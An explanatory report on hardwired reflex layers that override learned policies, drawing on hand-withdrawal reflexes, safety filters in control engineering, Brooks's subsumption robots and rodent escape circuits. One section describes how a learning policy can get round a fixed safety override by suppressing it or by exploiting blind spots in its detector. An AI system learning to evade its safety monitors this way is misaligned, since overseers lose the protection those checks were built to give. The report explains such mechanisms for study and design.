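# Hardwired reflex layers beneath learned policies: how fixed danger responses override a learning controller

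## What a reflex layer is and how it can take control

A reflex layer is a part of an agent (an animal, a person or a machine) whose response to danger comes from evolution or a designer and does not change as the agent learns. Even when most of the agent's behavior is learned, the reflex layer takes over at certain moments.

A cook lifts a pan off the stove, finds the handle far hotter than expected, and tries to hold on for the two steps to the counter to save dinner. The hand lets go anyway. Until then, a *learned policy* had been controlling the hand. A learned policy is a rule, acquired from experience, for choosing an action in each situation, and here the action was to keep holding the pan. Painful heat at the skin was the *trigger*. It activated circuitry in the spinal cord, which is the reflex layer in this example. The *override* was the replacement of holding on by letting go.

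### What happens in the hand

Laboratory studies usually use an electric shock to a finger in place of the pan. In *Differential processing of nociceptive input within upper limb muscles*, Eckert, Poston and Riley (2018) had 22 adults grip a handle and tense one muscle at a time to a steady 5% of its maximum while following their muscle activity on a screen. Each person then received a shock at ten times the weakest current they could feel. Activity in a thumb muscle fell to about 31% of its earlier level, starting 57 milliseconds after the shock and lasting 89 milliseconds, then rebounded to about 170%. Activity in shoulder muscles fell only to about 70%, and for less than half as long. The participants' task was to keep contracting throughout, so the spinal cord was partly overriding a command from the brain for less than a tenth of a second.

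The protective response combines letting go with the withdrawal reflex, in which muscles further up the limb contract and pull it away. Isoardo, Ardito and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Processing and Flexor Afferent Responses in Upper Limbs*, describe how ongoing activity in the hand muscles stops while relaxed muscles in the arm and forearm contract. *Paul Hoffmann and the cutaneous silent period test* suggests that this pattern serves to stop reaching and grasping while leaving the muscles that retract the limb free to work. Eckert, Riley and colleagues (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, shocked ten people whose arms were at rest and recorded contractions after 78 milliseconds at the back of the shoulder and 86 milliseconds in a forearm muscle.

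A deliberate response takes much longer. In *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement*, Lynn, Van Dessel and Brass (2013) heated volunteers' wrists to a painful temperature and let them end the pain by pressing a button. The volunteers took an average of 567 milliseconds to press on cue and 807 to press by choice. The comparison somewhat overstates the reflex's advantage, because a completed button press includes seeing a cue and moving a finger, whereas the spinal figures measure only the time to the first change in muscle activity. Even so, the cook's grip begins to weaken well before any decision to let go could take effect.

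### What is fixed and what is learned

Reflexes are fixed only to a degree. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, who described the flexion reflex of the limb in 1910, took reflexes to be stereotyped. Isoardo and colleagues note that this view has changed, since a frightening stimulus, for example, can make the withdrawal reflex stronger. *Identification of a novel spinal nociceptive-motor gate control for Aδ pain stimuli* reports that rats withdraw a paw only after finding a stable stance. The human withdrawal reflex is also not wholly innate, because movement and touch shape it in the period after birth.

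The withdrawal reflex counts as a reflex layer because learning in adulthood hardly changes it. In a 2013 experiment, Eckert and colleagues had participants respond to a mild, painless pulse with a fast push or pull of the arm, 200 times. Some practiced movements went in the direction of withdrawal and some went against it. Afterwards the withdrawal was as strong as before and went the same way, though it started six to eight milliseconds later in two muscles. With ten people and a single session per movement, the experiment cannot rule out slower change over years of kitchen work. But a different kind of training had a similar result. *Beep Tones Attenuate Pain following Pavlovian Conditioning* describes people who learned to associate a tone with pain relief. The tone then reduced the pain they felt, but it did not weaken the withdrawal reflex in their legs any more than it did in a control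 group. The same reflex is intact in paraplegic patients, which suggests that the spinal cord can produce it alone.

Danger responses differ in how much of them is learned. In a pure reflex, such as letting go of a hot handle, both the trigger and the response are fixed. In a *Pavlovian response*, the trigger is learned but the response is still fixed. *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* gives the example of someone who has learned that a car horn often comes just before an accident, and who freezes at the sound. The freezing itself isn't learned, and it happens whether or not it helps. A pedestrian in the middle of the road, for example, would do better to jump. In an *instrumental action*, both the trigger and the response are learned. A cook who folds a towel around the hot handle has learned when to do it and what to do, and would stop if towels turned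 out not to work.

### Proposed and executed actions

The terms for the learned controller come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of learning from reward and punishment. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as holding a hot pan two steps from the counter. An *action* is anything the agent can do next. *Reward* is a number that measures how well things have just gone, positive for getting dinner to the counter and negative for a burn. A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of an action in a state is the total it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy.

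*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) models the Pavlovian system as learning a value for each stimulus, and the instrumental system as learning a value for each combination of stimulus and action. The Pavlovian system can therefore learn that hot handles are bad, but not that letting go of a particular one would be worse.

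Write $s$ for the state and $\pi$ for the learned policy. Then $\pi(s)$ is the *proposed action*, what the policy chose, and the *executed action* is what the agent did after any override. The simplest override is a switch:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{reflex}} & \text{if the trigger is on} \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the safety methods of control engineering to generative AI, uses the same rule with a monitor that outputs a number. When the number is above zero, the task policy acts; otherwise, a fallback policy does. A theorem in the paper holds for any fallback, however crude, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will keep the system safe. This condition matters because a fallback only works if it starts in time. For example, a clumsy emergency brake that comes on while there is room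 to stop is safer than a superb one that comes on a metre from the wall.

In engineering, a *safety filter* is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects any it classifies as unsafe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists its parts as a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. These correspond to the trigger, the reflex response and the rule for when and how the response replaces the policy's choice. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that its wearer controls with muscle signals but that also has a withdrawal reflex, similar to a person's reflex to a hot pan. In a representative trial at 65 °C, the reflex drove the command to open the hand to its maximum and cut the command to close it. The wearer's muscle signals changed only after a warning tingle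 reached the skin, and then added to a release that had already begun.

### Four rules for settling control

The rule that settles which layer controls behaviour is the *arbitration* rule, and the switch is only one form of it.

Under *fixed priority*, a designer ranks the layers once, and when two are active together, the higher one controls the motors. *Sequential Localizing and Mapping* describes Brooks's layered robots as working this way. For example, a robot whose obstacle-avoidance layer outranks its wandering layer will always turn away from a wall. The designer need not rank the danger response highest, and any active layer ranked above a reflex will override it.

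A *threshold* gives the reflex control when a sensed or predicted quantity crosses a limit. For example, a robot brakes once a wall is less than half a metre away. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* includes safety filters that use a refined version, where the limit is the edge of the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. The policy has full control anywhere inside that set. In principle no switch could interfere less, but if the policy keeps steering towards the edge, control switches back and forth and the motion becomes erratic.

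With a *weighted sum*, both layers contribute all the time. Dorfman and Gershman combine the two systems' values for each action in this way:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-w)\,Q_{\text{instrumental}}(s,a) + w\,Q_{\text{Pavlovian}}(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the combined value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the fixed tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience gives holding the pan a value of 10 and dropping it 4, while the fixed tendency gives holding 0 and dropping 12. At $w = 0.2$ the totals are 8 for holding and 5.6 for dropping, so the cook holds on. At $w = 0.5$ they are 5 and 8, so the cook drops the pan. The two totals are equal at $w = 1/3$. This kind of rule can produce an override without a separate switching mechanism. Below $w = 1/3$, the fixed tendency still narrows the margin by which the learned choice wins.

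The *smallest safe correction* keeps as much of the proposed action as safety allows:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \underset{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert a - \pi(s) \rVert$$

The rule chooses, from all the actions that are safe in the current state, the one closest to what the policy proposed. For example, a robot arm moving too fast towards a person slows down just enough to be safe. The closest safe action often lies right on the border of the unsafe ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of such methods, warns that small numerical errors can then produce an unsafe action, and proposes aiming some distance inside the border. In the hardware task studied in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), corrections that stayed close to the policy's command left considerably more hazard than a plain retreat did,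 with no measurable gain in completed tasks.

Real systems combine these rules. A self-driving car in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tracks how much room it would have left if it started braking now. When that margin falls below a threshold, a safety filter blends the policy's command with braking at a fixed ratio, so it uses both a threshold and a weighted sum.

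### Why fix a response at all

Learning is more flexible than hardwiring, so a response that learning cannot improve needs some justification. One reason for such a response is that nobody learns from an error that kills them, as Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*. Where a single error is fatal, the right response has to be there beforehand. Even when errors are survivable, finding out what each action does takes data, and working out the best one takes computation. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* argues that built-in tendencies reduce the need for both, and that either can be demanding or dangerous when harm threatens. A third reason is speed, which the figures for the hand illustrate.

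Such a response will tend to be triggered easily. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* suggests that the relative harm of omissions and false alarms over evolutionary history probably determined which cues set off these responses. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $L$ the loss from failing to respond to a real danger, and $F$ the loss from responding to nothing. Responding is better on average when $pL > (1-p)F$, that is, when $p > F/(F+L)$. If a serious burn is a hundred times worse than a dropped pan, the hand should open whenever the chance of a burn exceeds about 1%, and the great majority of drops at that threshold may be unnecessary. A fixed response is also inflexible, so one that suits a whole class of situations on average will still go off in the particular ones where it does harm.

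### How learning gets round a reflex

An agent that repeatedly suffers this loss can learn from it. Even if it cannot change the reflex, it may find behaviour that triggers the override less often or reduces its effect. In this report, *routing around the reflex* means learning such behaviour, and it takes four forms.

The cook *acts before the trigger* by using a towel. The pan gets to the counter without the skin reaching a painful temperature, and the reflex can still pull the hand away if the towel slips.

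*Suppressing the response* means withholding it while the trigger is still present. *Grin and bear it!* gives the everyday example of not dropping a cup of coffee that feels too hot. Lynn and colleagues' participants did something similar when cued to endure heat, but they were resisting the urge to press a button, so this isn't evidence that they could have suppressed a spinal reflex. However, *Modulation of the nociceptive withdrawal reflex in walking* describes "top-down modulation", in which higher brain centres influence how the spinal cord processes pain signals.

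An agent can avoid situations that trigger the reflex, much as a cook might give up frying to avoid burns and dropped pans. But the agent then loses whatever those situations had to offer, including any chance to discover that one of them is now safe. The cook, for example, would never find out that a new pan has a cool handle.

When a policy learns to *exploit gaps in the detector*, the danger remains but the detector no longer signals it. For example, if a robot hand has heat sensors only in its fingertips and its policy earns reward for every pan delivered, the policy may learn to carry hot pans in the palm. It can do this without representing anywhere that it has evaded something. Designers can easily leave such gaps by accident. In the battery-recycling tests, a monitor that waited for contact missed many hazardous events because they occurred while the parts were still apart. That gap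 came from the detector's design, and there was no sign in the tests that the policy had learned to use it.

Using a towel and giving up frying both leave the protection intact. Suppressing the reflex or a gap in its detector removes that protection at the moment of danger. This can help the agent when, for example, the coffee is hot but not hot enough to injure it, but it can also lead to the injury the reflex was there to prevent.

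To understand how any reflex layer works in practice, we can ask what determines when it takes over, how much flexibility is lost, and how learning changes it over time. When a cook touches a hot pan, the spinal cord triggers the withdrawal in response to signals from the skin, with some influence from the brain. The loss of flexibility means the cook occasionally drops the food. With experience, the cook learns to use a towel, but the reflex itself hardly changes.

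## Brooks's layered robots

In the early 1980s, engineers usually controlled a mobile robot with a chain of programs. One turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the next used the model to plan, and the last carried out the plan. The robot could do nothing until every program in the chain worked, and the world could change while the robot was planning. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed an alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He first built a complete controller that only kept the robot from touching things. Once it worked, he added a second layer for wandering around and part of a third for exploring, without changing the first.

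Brooks called this the *subsumption architecture* because each new layer subsumes, or takes over, some of the work of the layers below. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney later compared it with the organisation of the vertebrate brain. Brooks's first robot did not learn, so its upper layers were programmed rules. But its bottom layer was a reflex layer, and Brooks published enough of the wiring to trace which parts of that layer the others could override.

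### Machines joined by wires

Each layer consists of small modules, each of which is a *finite state machine*, a program that is in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks wrote. The modules share no memory and have no central controller. They communicate only through "wires" that connect one module's output to another's input. An input keeps only the latest message, so a module that reads too slowly misses earlier ones.

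A new layer takes control by attaching its own wires to this network. In *suppression*, a message from the new wire replaces a module's usual input and blocks the usual source for a set time, so the layer can substitute one action for another. In *inhibition*, the new wire blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it, which can only prevent an action. For example, the exploring layer inhibits wandering to keep the robot in place while it takes pictures.

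How long a message suppresses a wire matters for safety. In the 1986 version, a single message could suppress a wire for a long period. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each message holds for only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. A higher layer then has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If a fault makes it stop sending them, the reflex beneath it takes effect again almost immediately. However, a layer that failed by repeating a bad command would keep the reflex suppressed.

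### Allen meets an obstacle

The robot in the 1986 paper, which Brooks later called Allen, was about 43 cm wide and had a ring of twelve sonars. Suppose that only its bottom layer is running, and that it is standing in an open space when someone walks up to it. A sonar module turns the echoes into a map of nearby points. Another module treats each point as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes:

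$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^{2}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to point $i$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length one that points from the robot towards it. The minus sign makes each push point away from the obstacle. Suppose a person half a metre in front pushes the robot backwards with a force of $1/0.5^2 = 4$, and a wall one metre to the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1. The total force points backwards, tilted 14 degrees away from the wall. A module called Runaway checks whether the total force is large enough and, if so, sends a command to turn in that direction and roll forward.

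The robot ignores any new heading until it has finished this movement, so Runaway can't steer it around a chair in its path. A separate module, Collide, provides the halt reflex. It monitors the sonar map and, when something is straight ahead, sends a halt message directly to the module that drives the robot forward. Once the robot has stopped, it accepts headings again, and Runaway can send it somewhere else. With both responses, Allen could manage with very roughly calibrated sonars.

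Allen ran for several hours without hitting anything, but the moving obstacles it met were deliberately slow. Brooks acknowledged that a fast object or a very cluttered room could cause a collision. The reflex also made Allen retreat from harmless things. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

### Which parts a higher layer could replace

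Obstacle avoidance was Allen's lowest layer, so it did not automatically override the others. Allen ran away only when no higher layer was sending it elsewhere.

The wandering layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds. One of its modules, Avoid, treated the heading as a force and added it to the push from obstacles. It sent the result to the module that turned the robot, where it suppressed the command from Runaway. Suppose the heading counts as a forward force of 2. An obstacle one metre ahead pushes back with a force of 1, so the robot keeps going. At half a metre the push is 4, and the robot retreats. The two forces balance at about 0.7 metres. So although the wandering layer suppressed Runaway's command, the robot's motion was close to a weighted sum of wandering and avoidance.

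The push from obstacles still affected Allen's heading only because Brooks had built it into the wandering layer. If that layer had sent its random headings straight to the turning module, the architecture would have let them replace the run-away response completely. The replacement was also temporary. Allen sometimes wandered a little too close to an obstacle, and Runaway then reacted as before.

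Neither the wandering layer nor the exploring layer had a wire that could suppress or inhibit the halt reflex's message, and Brooks reports that the reflex went on operating "autonomously and unchanged" beneath the wandering layer. A higher layer could send Allen towards a wall, but the reflex would still stop it before it hit. The reflex was protected by the absence of such a wire, not by its rank, and a later designer could have added one.

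The reflex also depended on the sonars detecting the wall. The roboticist Erann Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that sound can bounce off a surface at an angle, like light off a mirror, so the sonar can miss an obstacle. A robot that reacts only to its current readings can then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier.

Adding forces together could also leave Allen stuck. A sonar error during exploration sometimes made it choose a destination behind a wall. It usually stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, because the remaining force was too weak for the avoid module to send a command. After the robot had been idle for a few seconds, a module in the exploring layer started a search for a new destination.

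Brooks's group wired other robots differently. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, had a halt reflex that stayed active while a higher layer chased moving objects. The cars followed their targets at a short distance, although no module was designed to keep that distance. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, hid in dark corners. When it detected a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, a higher layer suppressed this whole protective response and drove the robot towards where the noise had been. Squirt went back to hiding when that movement timed out.

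### Adding learning

Two early experiments added learning in opposite ways. In the first, the robot had ready-made behaviours and learned when to use them. In the second, the designers specified when each behaviour applied, and the robot learned the behaviours themselves.

The first robot was Genghis, which weighed one kilogram and had six legs and twelve motors. Brooks originally designed its walking network by hand. *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* explains that most animals have a good deal of skill built in, and individual learning adds to it. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) then had Genghis learn to coordinate its legs. Belly contact with the floor counted as negative feedback because it meant the legs had failed to hold the robot up. The learning algorithm looked for the conditions under which each behaviour was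 most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback, and Genghis learned to walk forward. Belly contact was a fixed danger signal, but it taught the robot rather than taking over its legs.

The method did not transfer well to a robot with four legs. Taylor (1993), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, tried several variations in simulation, and with the best one the robot fell only occasionally. Adding random errors to the leg movements, as a real robot would have, sometimes made performance drastically worse. Part of the difficulty may be that a four-legged robot can't safely lift two legs at once, while a six-legged one can lift three and still stand on a stable tripod.

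The second robot, OBELIX, pushed boxes around a laboratory. In *Automatic Programming of Behavior-based Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan and Connell (1991) divided the task into three behaviours with a fixed order of priority.

| Behaviour, highest priority first | When it applied | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While the robot was stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward again | −3 for staying stalled |
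| Pushing | While the robot was pushing a box, and for 5 steps after losing contact | +1 for moving forward in contact with the box | −3 for losing the box |
| Finding | Always | +3 for moving forward and detecting something close ahead | −1 for moving forward and detecting nothing close |

OBELIX could move forward or turn left or right by one of two angles. Each behaviour learned which of these five actions to take by *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of every action's value in every state and corrects it after each step:

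$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the robot has reached, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the one calculated from the latest step, and $\beta$ sets how much of that gap to close. The robot took the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

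OBELIX's sensors could distinguish 262,144 states, so a training run of 2,000 steps could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Mahadevan and Connell therefore tested two ways of applying what the robot learned in one state to similar ones. With the first, which grouped states statistically, OBELIX spent 72 steps pushing a box when it used separate behaviours and 35 when a single learner handled the whole task. With the second, which compared states sensor by sensor, the figures were 65 and 27.

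Even in the best result, the robot was pushing a box less than 4% of the time. Mahadevan and Connell say this is partly because boxes are hard to detect with sonar. Hayes (2007) explains in *RL Lecture 13* that when the robot turned slightly, a small object could disappear until the next sensor picked it up. At the end of its run, the finding behaviour's average reward was 29% of the way from the worst possible to the best possible, better than random choice but worse than a hand-written program.

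The fixed order may not be what doubled the score. The single learner received a reward only when it was already pushing a box, while the three behaviours received rewards much more often, and the designers had built in their knowledge of when each one applied. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), a companion paper, attributes the advantage to these two features. To isolate the effect of the order, Mahadevan and Connell would have needed to compare it with another fixed order or with one the robot learned.

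The fixed order of behaviours limited what OBELIX could do. The robot counted as stuck whenever its motor current rose above a set limit. If a heavy box raised the current that far, the robot had to stop pushing and free itself, even if a little more effort would have moved the box. It also could not learn to abandon one box for a better one, because pushing always outranked finding. Little in its training taught it to avoid getting stuck, because only the behaviour for getting unstuck received the penalty for stalling. Mahadevan and Connell hoped that later robots would learn the order as well as the actions.

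Unlike Allen, OBELIX gave its response to getting stuck the highest priority. Only the trigger and priority of this response were fixed, and the robot learned which actions to take, so the response was not a reflex. Learning added little, however. Choosing actions at random was much worse than learning for finding and pushing boxes, but not much worse for getting unstuck, because a stalled robot that thrashes around soon frees itself. A simple fixed response might have worked just as well.

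### Criticism of the wiring

A subsumption architecture can combine modules only by having one wire override another, and Gat argues that this stops working as robots become more complex. He draws on a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the method. Higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so nobody can design them independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can mean redesigning the whole controller. Allen's wandering layer, for example, took the push from one module of the avoidance layer and intercepted a command on its way to another, so a change to either module could have broken it.

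Hartley also found that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. Responses to danger are one such case. Allen's halt reflex was reliable only because Brooks had given the higher layers no way to interfere with it.

Gat's main example is Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from people's desks. He considered it the most capable robot built with subsumption, but knew of no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. In Tooth, a small robot that fetched foam cups, higher layers gave the lower ones advice instead of replacing their output. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran dozens of trials without failing. As Gat acknowledges, Herbert's task was much more ambitious, so the comparison is weak evidence that Herbert made mistakes because its higher layers overrode the lower ones.

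Around 1990, three groups developed another solution more or less independently. Their robots had fast feedback loops, a slow planner, and a *sequencer* between them that chose which loops to run and with what settings. A higher layer no longer had to change the internal workings of a danger response, but it could still leave the response switched off.

Brooks had a much better experience with subsumption than Hartley did. He reports that his group built Genghis's hand-designed controller one layer at a time, without altering any part that already worked. Debugging wasn't especially difficult, because they could watch what the robot did. His later programming language prevented one behaviour from accessing another's internals, which answers part of Hartley's complaint.

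Both accounts can be right, because Brooks is describing adding a layer on top and Hartley is describing changing one underneath. A danger response that never changes suits Brooks's method well, but the number of layers above it is a harder problem. In 1990 Brooks listed combining more than a dozen behaviours among the problems his approach still had to solve, and Herbert already used fifteen to control its arm.

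## Rats and mice: defences ordered by the closeness of the threat

Allen, Brooks's first robot, could respond to danger by stopping or moving away. A rat can stay in its nest, freeze, run, scream, jump or bite, and it can't do most of these at once. Freezing may keep a distant cat from noticing the rat, but it won't free the rat once the cat has caught it. The rat therefore needs a way to choose between defences as well as a way to interrupt learned behaviour. In 1988 the psychologists Fanselow and Lester proposed that both depend on *threat imminence*, which is how close a threat is, in space, time and probability, to doing harm. Their account, *predatory imminence theory*, still organises much of the research on defence in rodents.

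### Three modes of defence

A rat that feels safe divides its time as it prefers between eating, sleeping, mating and other activities. As a threat becomes more imminent, the rat moves through three modes of defence. Smith, Markowitz and colleagues (2022) compare these modes to anxiety, fear and panic in *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework*.

| Mode | What sets it off | What the rat does | What this achieves |
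|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-encounter | Past experience of danger, with no predator in evidence | Eats fewer but larger meals, approaches things cautiously with its body stretched out, retreats to the nest | Makes an encounter less likely |
| Post-encounter | A predator nearby, or a signal that harm is coming | Freezes | Makes detection and attack less likely |
| Circa-strike | Contact with a predator, or contact about to happen | Runs in bursts, jumps, struggles, screams | Gives the rat a chance of surviving the contact |

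Freezing helps a rat because movement draws a predator's attention and often triggers an attack, so a still rat may be safer even after the predator has seen it. The rat moves to a corner or up against an object before it freezes.

The evidence for the pre-encounter mode comes from rats that lived for long periods in an enclosure with a safe nest and a feeding area, where they pressed a lever for food. Experimenters gave them rare, random shocks through the floor of the feeding area. The rats made fewer trips but ate more on each one, so they maintained their weight while spending less time in the feeding area. This change looks more like a learned policy than a reflex, since it depends on experience and the rats keep feeding.

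Quach, Hughes and Chalasani (2025), in *Interdependence between SEB-3 receptor and NLP-49 peptides*, tested which modes depend on experience in a much simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*. They put one worm in an arena with a patch of bacteria to eat and four predatory worms, whose bites rarely kill an adult. From the start, a bitten worm shot away and often left the patch. Over several hours, the worms began to feed with their heads on the patch and their bodies outside it. After four hours in an arena where the patch had a narrow exit, they also hesitated to enter a new patch without predators. So the worm's circa-strike response is innate, and it learns the other two. Rodents have more built in, since they can freeze as well as flee at a threatening sight they have never met before, as *A specialized reciprocal connectivity suggests a link between the mechanisms* notes.

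### Why imminence is not measured in metres

Wild rats' defensive responses depend on their physical distance from a threat. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) summarise experiments on wild rats that could see a threat in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*. At more than 10 metres, the rats typically froze. Between 5 and 10 metres, they ran if they had an escape route, at a speed that depended on the threat's distance. Within half a metre, they stopped running and gave defensive cries, and at even closer range they leapt and bit.

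However, a rat can change modes while its distance from the threat stays the same. When experimenters raised only the probability of shock in the feeding area, still delivering it through the same floor, the rats stopped making up for missed trips and lost weight. Smith and colleagues point out that it took about the same probability of shock to suppress feeding as to make rats freeze.

The animal's state matters too. Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, gave eight mice ten shocks each over an hour and put another eight in the same kind of chamber without shocks. Four days later they returned all sixteen to that chamber and played bursts of white noise at 75 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. The mice that had been shocked were already freezing, and the noise set off a sudden burst of movement. The others barely reacted. A sudden change, without any physical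 contact, was enough to move the frightened mice from freezing to something like the circa-strike response.

However, the two groups made rapid darts equally often, and the shocked mice differed only in how violent their biggest movements were. The noise test took place where the shocks had happened, so the difference could reflect a lasting effect of stress, fear of that particular chamber, or both. In a test of pre-encounter behaviour on the second day, the shocked mice explored more slowly for one early minute but otherwise behaved much like the other group.

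The three modes also do not line up neatly with the distances. The theory puts flight in the circa-strike mode, around the moment of contact, yet the wild rats fled from threats at least 5 metres away. Treating a fast predator at that distance as about to make contact would reconcile the two, but imminence would then be inferred partly from the behaviour it is meant to explain. The shock experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters set the probability of shock themselves.

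### From the eye to the legs

A short pathway through the midbrain connects the sight of a predator to flight. The retina sends signals directly to the *superior colliculus*, a structure on the roof of the midbrain, where some cells respond to dark, expanding shapes like that of an approaching object. Stimulating the part of the colliculus nearest the midline, which receives the upper half of the visual field, makes rodents freeze or escape. Stimulating the outer part, which receives the lower half, makes them explore. This arrangement suits rodents because hawks hunt them from above and they find their food on the ground.

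The colliculus connects directly to the *periaqueductal gray*, a deeper midbrain area that launches defensive actions. Researchers have traditionally divided this area into columns, with the upper ones producing flight and a lower one at the side producing freezing. But the periaqueductal gray does more than relay commands. *Short-term synaptic dynamics in the ventrolateral and dorsomedial periaqueductal gray* describes a finding that, in complex fear tasks, most cells in the freezing column carry more information about the threat's probability, one of the three components of imminence, than about what the animal is doing.

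Learned threats reach the same machinery through the *amygdala*, a structure in the forebrain. After a light has come on just before a shock a few times, the light alone produces the defence, which is a Pavlovian response. The amygdala triggers freezing through its connection to the lower column of the periaqueductal gray.

### Which parts can act alone

The oldest evidence comes from animals with parts of the brain removed. Prescott and colleagues report that a cat or rat without its cerebral cortex still fights or escapes when attacked, though clumsily and often with little regard to circumstances. If surgeons also remove the rest of the forebrain above the hypothalamus, the midbrain defences still work, but they go off whenever their triggers appear, whether or not the response suits the situation. An animal left with only its hindbrain and spinal cord can make many of the component movements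 but cannot stand or walk unaided.

Stimulation provides similar evidence, since activating the upper side of the periaqueductal gray makes rodents run. But this shows only that the area can start an escape, and a rat might normally use another pathway in the brain. To find out, researchers have to switch off parts of the brain while the animal faces a threat.

In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018) silenced different brain regions in mice that had a shelter to run to. The threat was a dark spot that expanded overhead. When the team silenced excitatory cells in the colliculus, the mice showed no defensive response in about 62% of trials. When they silenced cells in the upper periaqueductal gray, the mice froze instead of fleeing, so they had evidently still detected the spot. Silencing the visual cortex or the amygdala made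 escapes somewhat less vigorous but did not stop them. Mice can therefore flee a looming shape largely without the amygdala, although it may be essential to many learned fears.

Other evidence makes it harder to say that the midbrain acts alone. *A basal ganglia circuit for learning to suppress escape behaviour*, a conference abstract, reports that destroying the tail of the striatum, a small part of the forebrain, abolished mice's escapes from innate threats. This seems odd, because the defence survives the loss of all the forebrain above the hypothalamus. One possible explanation is that this region mostly restrains the midbrain. Removing all of it would end the restraint, whereas removing only a part that normally lifts the restraint would leave the mouse unable to run. The studies that removed the whole region also used different animals and threats, so the results may not be directly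 comparable.

### How the brain computes the switch

The mice did not respond to every spot. Evans and colleagues varied its contrast and found that a darker spot made a mouse more likely to flee and made it run faster. A simple rule described both effects. If $T$ is the threat level and $\theta$ is a threshold, then

$$\text{flee if } T > \theta, \qquad \text{with a vigour that grows with } T - \theta$$

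The animal therefore switches to escape at a threshold, as a robot brakes half a metre from a wall, but the strength of its response is graded.

To see where this happens, the team used *calcium imaging*, which makes cells glow more brightly when they are active. Activity in the colliculus rose with the intensity of the threat and predicted whether the mouse would flee. Activity in the upper periaqueductal gray reflected the choice to flee and how vigorously the mouse fled. It did not rise in the same way when a mouse ran at a similar speed while foraging.

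The direct connection between the two areas is weak and unreliable, so a signal from the colliculus often has little or no effect on the cell that receives it. This keeps brief or faint activity from setting off an escape. Two mechanisms allow a serious threat to trigger one. Signals that arrive in quick succession have a growing effect (*short-term facilitation*), and cells in the colliculus excite one another, which strengthens and prolongs their activity.

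A toy calculation shows how a threshold of this kind can filter threats. Suppose that at each step half of the accumulated drive $x$ leaks away and the colliculus adds an amount $s$:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + s$$

If the threshold is 3, a faint shadow with $s = 1$ never makes the mouse run, because the drive rises from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never passes 2 however long the shadow lasts. A hawk with $s = 2$ raises the drive to 2, then 3, then 3.5, so the mouse runs at the third step. With $s = 4$, it runs at the first. These numbers are invented, and the real connection also strengthens with use, which further increases the difference between faint and strong threats.

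To test whether escape depends on this connection, the team weakened it with a drug that acted on genetically altered cells, and the mice stopped fleeing from the spot. Doubling the strength or the frequency of artificial stimulation in the colliculus did not restore escape. These tests used only three to five mice each, but the effect was large.

### A threshold that moves

A mouse is better off if its threshold for fleeing can change. By the rule in the first section, the more an animal would lose from a false alarm, the more probable the danger should be before it responds. A starving mouse loses more by abandoning its food, so it should tolerate more risk before running. Hungry mice do spend more time in threatening places.

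Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, found cells that could make such an adjustment. These cells fire continuously and inhibit the neighbouring cells that launch escape. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Neuroscientists Discover Brain Mechanisms Behind Escape Behavior* (2024), mice fled less often when the team increased this inhibition and more often when the team reduced it. Activating the cells during an escape made the mice stop before the shelter, and silencing them made the mice run past it.

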